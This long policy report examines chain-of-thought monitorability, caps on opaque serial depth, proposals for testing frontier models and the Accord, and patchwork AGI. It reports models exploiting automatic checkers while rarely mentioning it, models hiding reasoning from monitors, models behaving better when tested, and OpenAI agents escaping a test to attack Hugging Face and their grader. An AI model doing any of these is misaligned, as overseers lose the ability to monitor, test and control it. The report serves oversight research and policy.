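The entry for continuous latent thought assumes that nobody can translate the internal states into words. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors say it is unclear whether this is true, and that no precise definition of "interpretable" exists to settle it. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone, and asking what training optimised that state to do. Both methods leave room for judgement, which is the measure's main weakness, because a developer who marks one more point as readable can cut the calculated depth enormously without changing the model.

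### Recurrent depth and OpenAI's Astra

The looping in the illustration is called recurrent depth, which means that the model runs information through some or all of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This adds computation without adding parameters. It also keeps intermediate results in a much richer form, whereas a model that must write a token after each pass keeps only a small part of its latest result in the text. In a test model that Brown-Cohen and his co-authors built, a written token is one choice from a vocabulary of 151,936, which carries about 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind it consists of 2,048 numbers.

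On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used such a technique in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The technique reportedly improved Astra's performance but would leave less of the model's thinking visible. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) carried TechCrunch's account that recurrent depth lets Astra work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. Commentators revived the word "neuralese" for reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of in words.

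Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", Hashim reported. According to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 paper on monitorability.

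Pachocki's answer addresses only part of the worry. A chain of thought can stay legible while less and less of the reasoning happens in it. For example, the looping model's three words in the illustration might be plain English. A fuller answer would include how much Astra can do before it writes anything, and whether monitors catch its misbehaviour as often as they caught earlier models' misbehaviour.

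Greenblatt's alarm is also hard to assess without knowing how many times Astra loops. Looping twice roughly doubles a model's hidden depth, about the same as doubling the layers in a standard transformer. At fifty loops the change is drastic. Even then, recurrent depth with a fixed number of loops is less opaque than a continuous latent chain of thought, because the looping model still has to write a token at regular intervals, whereas a model using latent thought can go without writing one for as long as it keeps thinking.

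### Does the text reflect the reasoning?

All of this matters only if the chain of thought is reasonably faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this on two reasoning models, their own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1's did in 39%. Both were less faithful on a harder set of questions.

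The Anthropic researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high score from an automatic checker without doing the task. The model learned to exploit the checker on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

These results are evidence against treating a chain of thought as a full and honest explanation. They are less damaging to Shah and Dragan's argument from serial depth. Copying an answer from a hint takes hardly any computation, so the model had no need to write about it, and the argument doesn't imply that it would. The drop in faithfulness on harder questions fits this reading too, since a hint lets the model skip the difficult work however hard the question is. But the results do show that a monitor can miss simple cheats, which are common.

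Google DeepMind researchers tested the case the theory does cover. They chose tasks on which a model could do well only by reasoning in text, then checked whether it could still do well while hiding from a monitor what it was doing. The models struggled to do both. The tests support the view that long reasoning is hard to conceal, at least for the models of the time. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors expect that a developer could eventually train a model to do both, because a transformer can in theory hide undetectable messages in ordinary-looking text.

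OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a set of tests that measure how well models can control what they write while they think. Each test gives a model a problem and a rule about its chain of thought. For example, the model might have to work out a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules in its chain of thought only 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% when the rules applied to its final answer.

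This is reassuring, since a model that can't avoid a word when asked to will probably struggle to disguise a plot. But the inference is uncertain, because avoiding a word is a different skill from leaving out a motive, and the Anthropic tests suggest that models easily leave things out without trying.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. That seems right if the aim is to explain a decision, as when a hospital wants to know why a model recommended an operation. Monitoring is easier because it requires only enough evidence to raise an alarm. If a model's chain of thought leaves out nine of its ten reasons for a theft but includes the plan, a monitor can still catch the theft.

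### The window is narrowing anyway

By November 2026, OpenAI researchers had become more pessimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) tracked two indirect signs of monitorability through the stages of a model's development: how well the model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought. If either improves, the chain of thought becomes a less reliable guide to the model's reasoning.

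They found that, as expected, some changes in architecture help models reason without writing. Lower perplexity, which means the underlying model predicts text better, also helps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also make the chain of thought easier to control. The reinforcement learning result is surprising because the March study had associated more reinforcement learning with less control. Pachocki and his co-authors call both signs imperfect but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

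The result on perplexity is the most awkward for Shah and Dragan because, while a developer can refuse to build a looping model, every developer wants a model that predicts text better, and has pursued this since the first language models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered evidence from several sources that models with lower perplexity can do longer tasks without a chain of thought. draganover also asks all the leading laboratories to publish how these two measures relate in their models, as OpenAI has done.

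Tests from outside the companies show a similar pattern. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the models it tested before release. AISI is concerned about both live monitoring and investigations after an incident.

AI reasoning may not inevitably become unreadable, but keeping it fully readable seems to require more than avoiding a few designs. The better hope is probably that developers can slow the loss of readability enough to find other ways of overseeing models, such as reading their internal states directly. Slowing it would also help amplified oversight, because an AI system that helps people judge another system's work can do more when it sees that system's reasoning.

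### Capping opaque serial depth

A practical advantage of a cap is that a developer or regulator can apply it before anyone spends money on training. The program that Brown-Cohen and his co-authors released calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, where a calculation by hand can take hours. Its bounds for the Gemma 3 models were about 28% higher than the ones calculated by hand. For a cap, an overestimate is better than an underestimate, because a model that passes on an overestimate would also pass on the true figure.

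*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) tries to remove some of the judgement from deciding what counts as readable. It counts a point as a break in the hidden computation if it is rooted in natural language, and gives criteria for this that one can check from the architecture, the training recipe and the intended use. One criterion rules out training that treats tokens as continuous internal states and adjusts the model through them. The criteria allow ordinary prompting, reinforcement learning and distillation (training on another model's outputs).

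This makes the rule clearer, and also easier to follow because developers could keep training their models much as they do now. But a model could comply even if heavy reinforcement learning had made its chain of thought strange or misleading. A cap of this kind would keep the reasoning in tokens, but developers would still have to test whether the tokens meant what they appeared to mean.

Even a perfectly enforced cap on depth limits only the number of hidden steps, and better training lets a model do more reasoning in the same number. A person who has played chess for twenty years sees at a glance what a beginner has to work out move by move, though the expert's brain is no deeper. If models improve in the same way, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to keep the same amount of reasoning in view. That would be much harder to agree on than a fixed limit, because each new generation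 of models would need to have less depth than the last.

It is uncertain how much a cap would burden developers. Recurrent depth reportedly improved Astra, and a developer that gave it up would presumably need more written tokens or a larger model to get the same performance. But a cap would not block every new design. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors calculated a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, compared with 11,268 for the similarly sized Gemma 3 12B on the same calculator. The comparison slightly favors the mixture-of-experts model, because it had only 28 layers and its bound was calculated for a much shorter text. Developers could therefore keep making models bigger in ways that add little or no hidden depth.

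Competition is the more serious difficulty. If looping makes models better and only one company gives it up, customers will move to its competitors, and the world's most capable models will be opaque anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google and OpenAI, says that development choices could easily destroy the ability to monitor chains of thought. It recommends that companies publish standard tests of monitorability and report the results for each model. That would let customers and governments see which companies were giving up transparency, but it would not stop them.

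A binding cap would therefore need a law or an agreement among the leading developers. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, which is a legal reason to want a cap. A court trying to find out why an agent emptied a bank account would have much less evidence if the agent left no record of its reasoning.

### Proving that an opaque model is equally monitorable

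Shah and Dragan's alternative to a cap on depth would let developers build any model, as long as they can show that it doesn't weaken oversight. This is sensible in principle, because depth is only a proxy for whether people can follow a model's reasoning. If researchers learned to translate internal states reliably into words, a cap would rule out useful models for no benefit.

DiffusionGemma, an open Google model, shows what such a proof might involve. It drafts a whole block of text at once, rather than one token after another, and revises the draft over as many as 48 steps. If nobody can read what passes between the steps, its opaque serial depth is up to about 48 times that of a comparable standard model, though it usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that if the intermediate drafts are readable, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times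 the figure for the comparable Gemma 4 model. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the drafts are readable, which the depth calculation can't determine.

Researchers would have to answer this question with experiments. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors describe three kinds that OpenAI researchers had developed. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt for some runs and see whether a monitor can tell which ones from the chain of thought. In a process test, the monitor tries to identify the steps the model took to reach a correct answer. In an outcome test, it tries to predict a property of the answer, such as whether it contains a security flaw. A developer could run all three on a standard model and an opaque one, and compare how often the monitor was right.

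A good score would be far from proof, because the tests cover only the questions that researchers thought to ask, and a model might behave differently when it detects a test. Even readable drafts might not explain much, since each one shows the text at one moment and may not show why the model changed it. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give this as a reason diffusion models could be less transparent than other models of similar depth.

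The test also needs a baseline for the opaque model to match. If developers compare each new model with the one before, each could pass while being slightly less monitorable, within the margin of error, and these small losses could add up to a large one. A fixed baseline, such as the best standard transformers of 2025, would prevent this. But the UK and OpenAI findings suggest that new transformers without looping might fail it too, and a rule that almost every new model broke would probably not last.

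Another problem is that a cap applies to a design, whereas researchers can run these tests only on a trained model. By then the developer may have spent a great deal of money, and its staff would be under pressure to find that the model passes. To reduce this pressure, Redwood Research has proposed that outside reviewers examine the companies' evidence and run their own experiments about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new method significantly increases the opaque serial depth of a near-frontier model. The reviews would cover internal prototypes, and companies would publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning.

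Given the state of the tests, the cap looks like the better default for now, with an exception for developers who can show that their design is equally monitorable. A design with two or three times the usual depth might qualify on strong experimental results. Current tests seem much too weak to justify an exception for a design with fifty times the depth, because they would have to rule out misconduct in long stretches of reasoning that nobody can read.

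## Who should test the most capable models before release?

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. Demis Hassabis wants an outside body to test the most capable models from every company, including his own. He posted the proposal on X and LinkedIn (Reece, 2026) on 14 July 2026, two months before the institute republished it.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, argues that companies and countries are in a race in which "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology." He thinks AGI is probably only a few years away. He is confident that people can solve the technical problems, but only if they give themselves enough time.

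### Hassabis's procedure

The proposed body resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under federal supervision. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The United States sets up the standards body. Its board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money comes from industry, since the body needs highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power.
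2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and a threshold on each. A model that meets the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab". All other models are exempt.
3. Frontier Labs voluntarily share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release.
4. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It also looks for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and checks that the model writes out readable reasoning. Federal agencies and the US National Labs help where national security is involved.
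5. The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter. Companies help to design them at first, but later the body writes its own and keeps them secret.
6. Once the procedure has proved effective, a frontier model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
7. If the situation becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs.

The voluntary period is a trial of the tests as much as of the models. This is sensible, because a bad compulsory test could block a safe model or certify a dangerous one as safe. But Hassabis doesn't say when the trial would end or how anyone would judge whether the tests work. A company that disliked compulsory testing could keep arguing that the tests weren't ready.

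He also doesn't say what should happen if a model fails during the voluntary period. Presumably its developer could release it anyway, though that might be embarrassing.

### Why the tests would have to be secret

A developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass the test without making the model safer. Researchers call this overfitting. Suppose the body tests whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, and it publishes the 500 requests it uses. A developer trains its model on them until it refuses all 500. Testers then write 500 new requests of the same kind, and the model refuses only 400. Its safeguards fail about a fifth of the time, but its score on the published test is perfect.

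The developer in this invented example needn't be dishonest. Published questions spread across the internet, and a company may train on them without noticing. It may also improve its safeguards in good faith by working through the failures it knows about.

Companies could also game the thresholds that decide which models need testing. Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry prestige, so some developers might inflate their benchmark scores to qualify. Others might prefer to avoid the tests, and could train a model to do slightly worse on the known benchmarks without making it less capable at anything else. Secret questions would make both harder.

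Keeping the test questions secret is difficult. If the testing body sends them to a model running on the company's computers, the company could record them. The body could use each question only once, which would be expensive, or run its own copy of the model, which would give thieves a second place to steal the model's weights from.

Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to correct, since outsiders can't point out errors in questions they haven't seen. The body could reduce this problem by publishing old tests when it replaces them.

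### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for compulsory testing a month before Hassabis's essay appeared. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In September he went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

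Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, attacked the company Hugging Face and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

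He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with about the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

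On 30 November he turned these ideas into an outline for a US law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what the law would contain:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
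- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.
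- The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. Amodei wants the legal minimum to be 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

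### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the agreement was voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

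The Accord initially had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

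The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Since the standards are internal, six auditors might also check six companies against six different sets of rules. Stan points out that no deadline applies to the audits themselves.

### How the proposals compare

| | Hassabis, July | Amodei, September | Amodei, November | White House Accord, with December deadlines |
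|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | A standards body, with federal agencies and National Labs | Outside evaluators embedded in each company | Government agencies or licensed organisations, plus embedded evaluators | An internal team and an auditor the company hires |
| What is compulsory? | Nothing at first; later, passing before US deployment | Nothing yet, but governments should require embedded evaluators | Risk assessments, incident reports, testing and embedded evaluators | Nothing |
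| Who can block a model? | The body, in effect, once passing is compulsory | Companies hold models back under common limits, with government support | The government | The company itself |
| What triggers delay? | A failed compulsory test, or a situation serious enough for a slowdown | Models improving faster than companies can make them safe | An unacceptable risk, or a large jump in capability | No agreed trigger |

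The largest practical difference is when the rules begin to apply. Hassabis's tests come shortly before release, while Amodei's proposed law would also cover training and use inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face arose from a company's own testing, so a check before commercial release could have come too late to prevent it. Internal use will probably become more important as companies rely on their unreleased models to do research.

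### Coordinating a slowdown

A company that is three months ahead of its nearest competitor gives up half its lead if it alone waits six weeks, but keeps the whole lead if the competitor waits too. Amodei describes Anthropic's six-week delay as very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Companies can't easily arrange this among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break competition law. This is presumably why Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". A federally supervised body like the one Hassabis proposes might be able to make such an agreement lawful, though Congress would probably have to give it that power explicitly.

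It would also need some way to detect cheating. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but a company could promise to slow down and secretly keep training. Embedded evaluators would be much more likely to notice, and Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any promise about pace. Hassabis's plan has no equivalent, so it would probably need to borrow them from Amodei's.

Hassabis and Amodei seem to agree on the general direction. Trent (2026) reported in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September call within hours, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

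### Would the largest companies control the tests?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Trent says that the word "frontier" in Amodei's plan "functions like a moat", meaning it protects the leaders from competitors. Both were writing about Amodei, but the objection arguably applies more to Hassabis's proposal, because the companies would pay for the standards body and help write its first tests.

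As a partial answer, Hassabis would exempt startups and academics whose models fall below the frontier, include independent experts on the board, and have the government supervise the arrangement. The exemption addresses the worry about small competitors fairly well, at least until one of them catches up with the leaders and has to meet the same requirements.

Leniency is probably the more serious danger, because a body that depends on a few companies for money may be reluctant to fail their models. A fee fixed by law would help, since a company couldn't reduce it after a bad result.

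A company whose model causes harm could also use the fact that the model passed a test as a defense in court. Hassabis doesn't discuss this. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

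Critics can also point to Anthropic's conduct. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This is awkward for Amodei, but it supports compulsory rules more than it undermines them. He says himself that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

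### Is 30 days long enough?

Companies would share their models with the body "up to" 30 days before release, so a company that handed over a model three days before launch would still be taking part. Even 30 days is a short time to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because that may require experiments with people who have different levels of expertise. If testers found a serious flaw on day 25, the company would have to fix it in five days or postpone the launch.

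In Hassabis's favour, the testers could reuse most of their methods from one model to the next, and companies would keep working with the body to fix critical problems after release. Such fixes work when a model runs on the company's servers, because the company can change or withdraw it. But nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so open models seem to need a longer review.

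Embedded evaluators would relieve much of the time pressure, because they could study a model while the company was still training it. They could then use the final 30 days to confirm their findings.

### Are the tests good enough?

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, raised this problem in June about a proposal from OpenAI. Its *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified the legal structure much more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing, and that most of what would make the system work "has yet to be built". Hassabis's framework has the same gap because it leaves all three to the standards body.

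Some of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90% of the time. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks, it would cause serious harm about 100 times. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on situations where they expect trouble, but only if they guess those situations correctly.

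Secret questions wouldn't solve this or stop a model from detecting a test and behaving better than usual. The thresholds could also miss dangerous models. A specialised biology model might score too low on general benchmarks to require testing, yet be more useful to a terrorist than any Frontier-class model.

Hassabis replies, in effect, that the tests will improve with use, and that passing them should become compulsory only after they have been shown to work. This is a good reason to start with a voluntary scheme, but if AGI is only a few years away, the tests might not be ready in time. A reasonable compromise would be to require companies to submit their models for testing now, and to require them to pass only later. Testers would then see every frontier model, including those from companies that would not volunteer, and no weak test could block a release in the meantime.

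### Why should an American body decide?

People everywhere will use these models, but a body that works with American national security agencies may not win much trust abroad. Other governments might suspect it of being stricter with foreign models than with American ones.

Hassabis presents the US body as a first step towards shared international standards. He would apply the rules to every Frontier-class model in the US market, wherever its developer is based. This would give the body influence over any company that wants American customers, but much less over a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights online, because people outside the United States could still use the model to attack American targets.

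The problem is more serious in a coordinated slowdown, because Chinese companies could catch up while American ones waited. Stanton reports that Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection for model weights. These measures might preserve the American lead during a slowdown, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate on safety. Amodei wants both the lead and the cooperation, and he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

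### What had been adopted by December 2026

By early December, the United States had neither created Hassabis's standards body nor enacted a federal law requiring frontier models to pass a safety test. The main measures in place were the Accord and the task force that oversees it. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines. Anthropic had brought in embedded evaluators and adopted its 14-day waiting period, but it did so voluntarily and could presumably reverse either decision.

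Stronger rules could come from the White House or Congress. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make the Accord binding. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto any regulation the Democrats passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that some Republicans would work with Democrats on AI safety.

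## Will AGI be one system or a society of agents?

Hassabis and Amodei both want testers to examine each company's frontier models, which makes most sense if the first AGI is a single model. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton and colleagues argue that the first AGI may instead be a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. Google DeepMind researchers had published a similar idea, the patchwork AGI hypothesis, nine months earlier.

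Groups of agents can almost certainly do some things that their members can't do alone. There is much weaker evidence that a group will reach AGI long before a single model does.

### The argument from evolution

Bratton and colleagues expect the next leap in intelligence to be social because they regard the major transitions in the history of life as highly social. Single cells joined to form animals and plants, and people built cultures that no individual could have invented.

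Two of them had made this case in more detail in March with James Evans of the University of Chicago, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). They reject the old picture of a single machine mind that improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. They think intelligence has usually grown when individuals found new ways to combine what they knew. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing and law let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not need to understand how they served the economy.

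Today's AI agents are already made up of several parts. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) quotes the essay's description of an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude". A coding agent, for example, might use one model to plan, a cheaper one to search through files, and an ordinary program to run tests. The user sees a single assistant, but the combination of parts may change from one task to the next.

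If an agent's parts can change while its abilities stay much the same, some of those abilities must depend on how the parts fit together. Bratton and colleagues therefore expect the intelligence of a large network to come mostly from its orchestration, the software and rules that divide work among models, tools and people and combine the results. Evans and colleagues compare this to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. According to Neely, the essay also claims that good orchestration can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

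The essay therefore concludes that general ability could emerge when somebody finds a better way to combine existing agents, even if nobody has trained a new model.

### Where the comparison with biology fails

Termite colonies show that a group can do more than its members can alone. *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) gives the example of African termites, which are a few millimetres long and build nests six or seven metres high. But a termite colony is good at only a few things and can't learn unrelated skills, whereas AGI requires breadth above all.

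Evans and colleagues also claim that earlier leaps in intelligence were not upgrades to individual brains. They cite a finding that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups rather than with the difficulty of the habitat. But this evidence partly contradicts their claim. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who made the finding, compared group size with the size of the neocortex, a part of each animal's own brain, so living in groups seems to have favoured better individual brains. A chimpanzee raised among people never learns to talk as they do, which suggests that access to human society is not enough on its own.

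Another difference is that the parts of an organism share an interest in its survival. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose work on major transitions Evans and colleagues draw on, emphasised that the parts lose the ability to reproduce independently. A liver cell has little to gain from competing with its neighbours, because its genes survive only if the whole body reproduces. A purchasing agent and a sales agent, however, have different owners who want different prices. Together they resemble a market more than a body. Like a body, a market can do things that none of its members can, but it is less likely to pursue a single aim.

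Biologists don't fully agree about what caused the transitions, either. Complex cells arose after one microbe began living permanently inside another and became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Rao (2026), in *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, notes that the order of events is still uncertain. On some theories the merger made later complexity possible, while on others the host cell was already fairly complex. It is similarly unclear whether orchestration is making AI models more capable or models have simply become good enough for orchestration to work.

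The most serious weakness of the argument from evolution is that engineers have options evolution lacked. People had to cooperate to get beyond the limits of one brain, because nobody can double the size of a brain or copy what it has learned into another. A developer can train a larger model, and train it on the work of a whole team of agents. The history of life is evidence that combining individuals is one route to greater intelligence, but not that this route will be faster than building a better individual.

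Outside researchers have begun to examine the comparison, though not very independently. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that met a week before the essay appeared. The group considered whether symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms combine into a new form of life, is a useful way to think about people and AI. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas were among the organisers, and Google paid for part of the meeting. Evans called the approach promising, and the group is planning a position paper.

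### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

The idea that intelligence could come from many limited parts is older than language models. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, each too simple to think. He called these processes agents, although they were much simpler than today's AI agents and all belonged to one mind. In 2019 Eric Drexler, who studies future technologies, proposed that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many specialised AI services than from one all-purpose agent.

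Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) build on Drexler's proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people can routinely do, and suggest that a network of agents might meet this definition before any single agent does. They start from the observation that AI is good at some tasks and poor at others, much the same inconsistency that the institute's directors see in current systems. Agents also have different tools, and the software around an agent often makes it better at one kind of work and worse at others. One agent's strengths may therefore cover another's weaknesses.

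They illustrate this with a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides it up.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

Suppose the filings show revenue of $80 million, $92 million and $101 million over three years. Agent D calculates that growth fell from 15% to about 10%, and Agent B finds that a large competitor entered the market in the third year. Agent A can then write that growth slowed as competition increased. Neither Agent B nor Agent C could have written that sentence, because B couldn't calculate the trend and C had only the revenue figures.

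Let *Sᵢ* be the set of tasks that agent *i* can do alone. If a network only sends each task to the best agent for it, the network can do everything in the union *S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ*. If it can also break tasks up and combine the results, it can do some tasks outside the union, such as the financial report. The network becomes a patchwork AGI when the tasks it can do include everything people can routinely do, although no single *Sᵢ* does.

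Neither method helps with an ability that every agent lacks. For example, if no agent can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one, adding a hundred more like them probably won't help. Shared weaknesses are likely because many agents run on the same few models. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies should be less likely to work against each other. But copies also have much the same skills, and the hypothesis depends on agents having different ones.

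### How a patchwork could form

A company that built such a system on purpose could add safeguards during development. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a system that forms spontaneously. Agents need a way to find and understand one another, and standard protocols increasingly provide this. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, while Agent2Agent lets them communicate. If connecting and deploying agents stays expensive, networks will remain sparse and general ability will emerge later, if at all. If the cost falls to almost nothing, networks could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards.

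A network of agents might become an AGI gradually, as agents with new skills join. It could also happen suddenly, if somebody introduces an orchestrator that is much better at dividing up tasks and assigning them. The network may not need a central orchestrator, because agents could ask one another for help or buy services on a market.

People might be part of the patchwork too. This complicates the definition, because any group that includes people can trivially do everything people can. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a mixed group as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work while people did only narrow tasks. A group in which an agent hired someone to photograph a building would qualify, but one in which a manager used twenty agents to prepare a presentation would not.

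### What the evidence shows about teams

Results from 2026 strongly support the claim that the software around a model matters. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI system can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to its task, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

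This is good evidence that a model's score can badly understate what the whole system can do. But the improvement came from letting the same model keep its earlier reasoning, so it is not evidence for a society of agents. If anything, it suggests that one model with a good memory can do this kind of task without a team.

The attack on Hugging Face is a more natural example of group ability, but it is harder to interpret. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Ananthaswamy asks whether their interactions let them do something that each agent would have been unlikely to do alone. Researchers can't tell from the incident because it had no comparison group. To find out, they would have to run the same agents again without the message board but with the same total computing time.

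Teams also have drawbacks, because one agent's mistake can make the whole result wrong. Suppose each of the four agents in the financial example does its part correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the report will be right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If a checker caught half of each agent's errors, this would rise to about 90% (0.975⁴).

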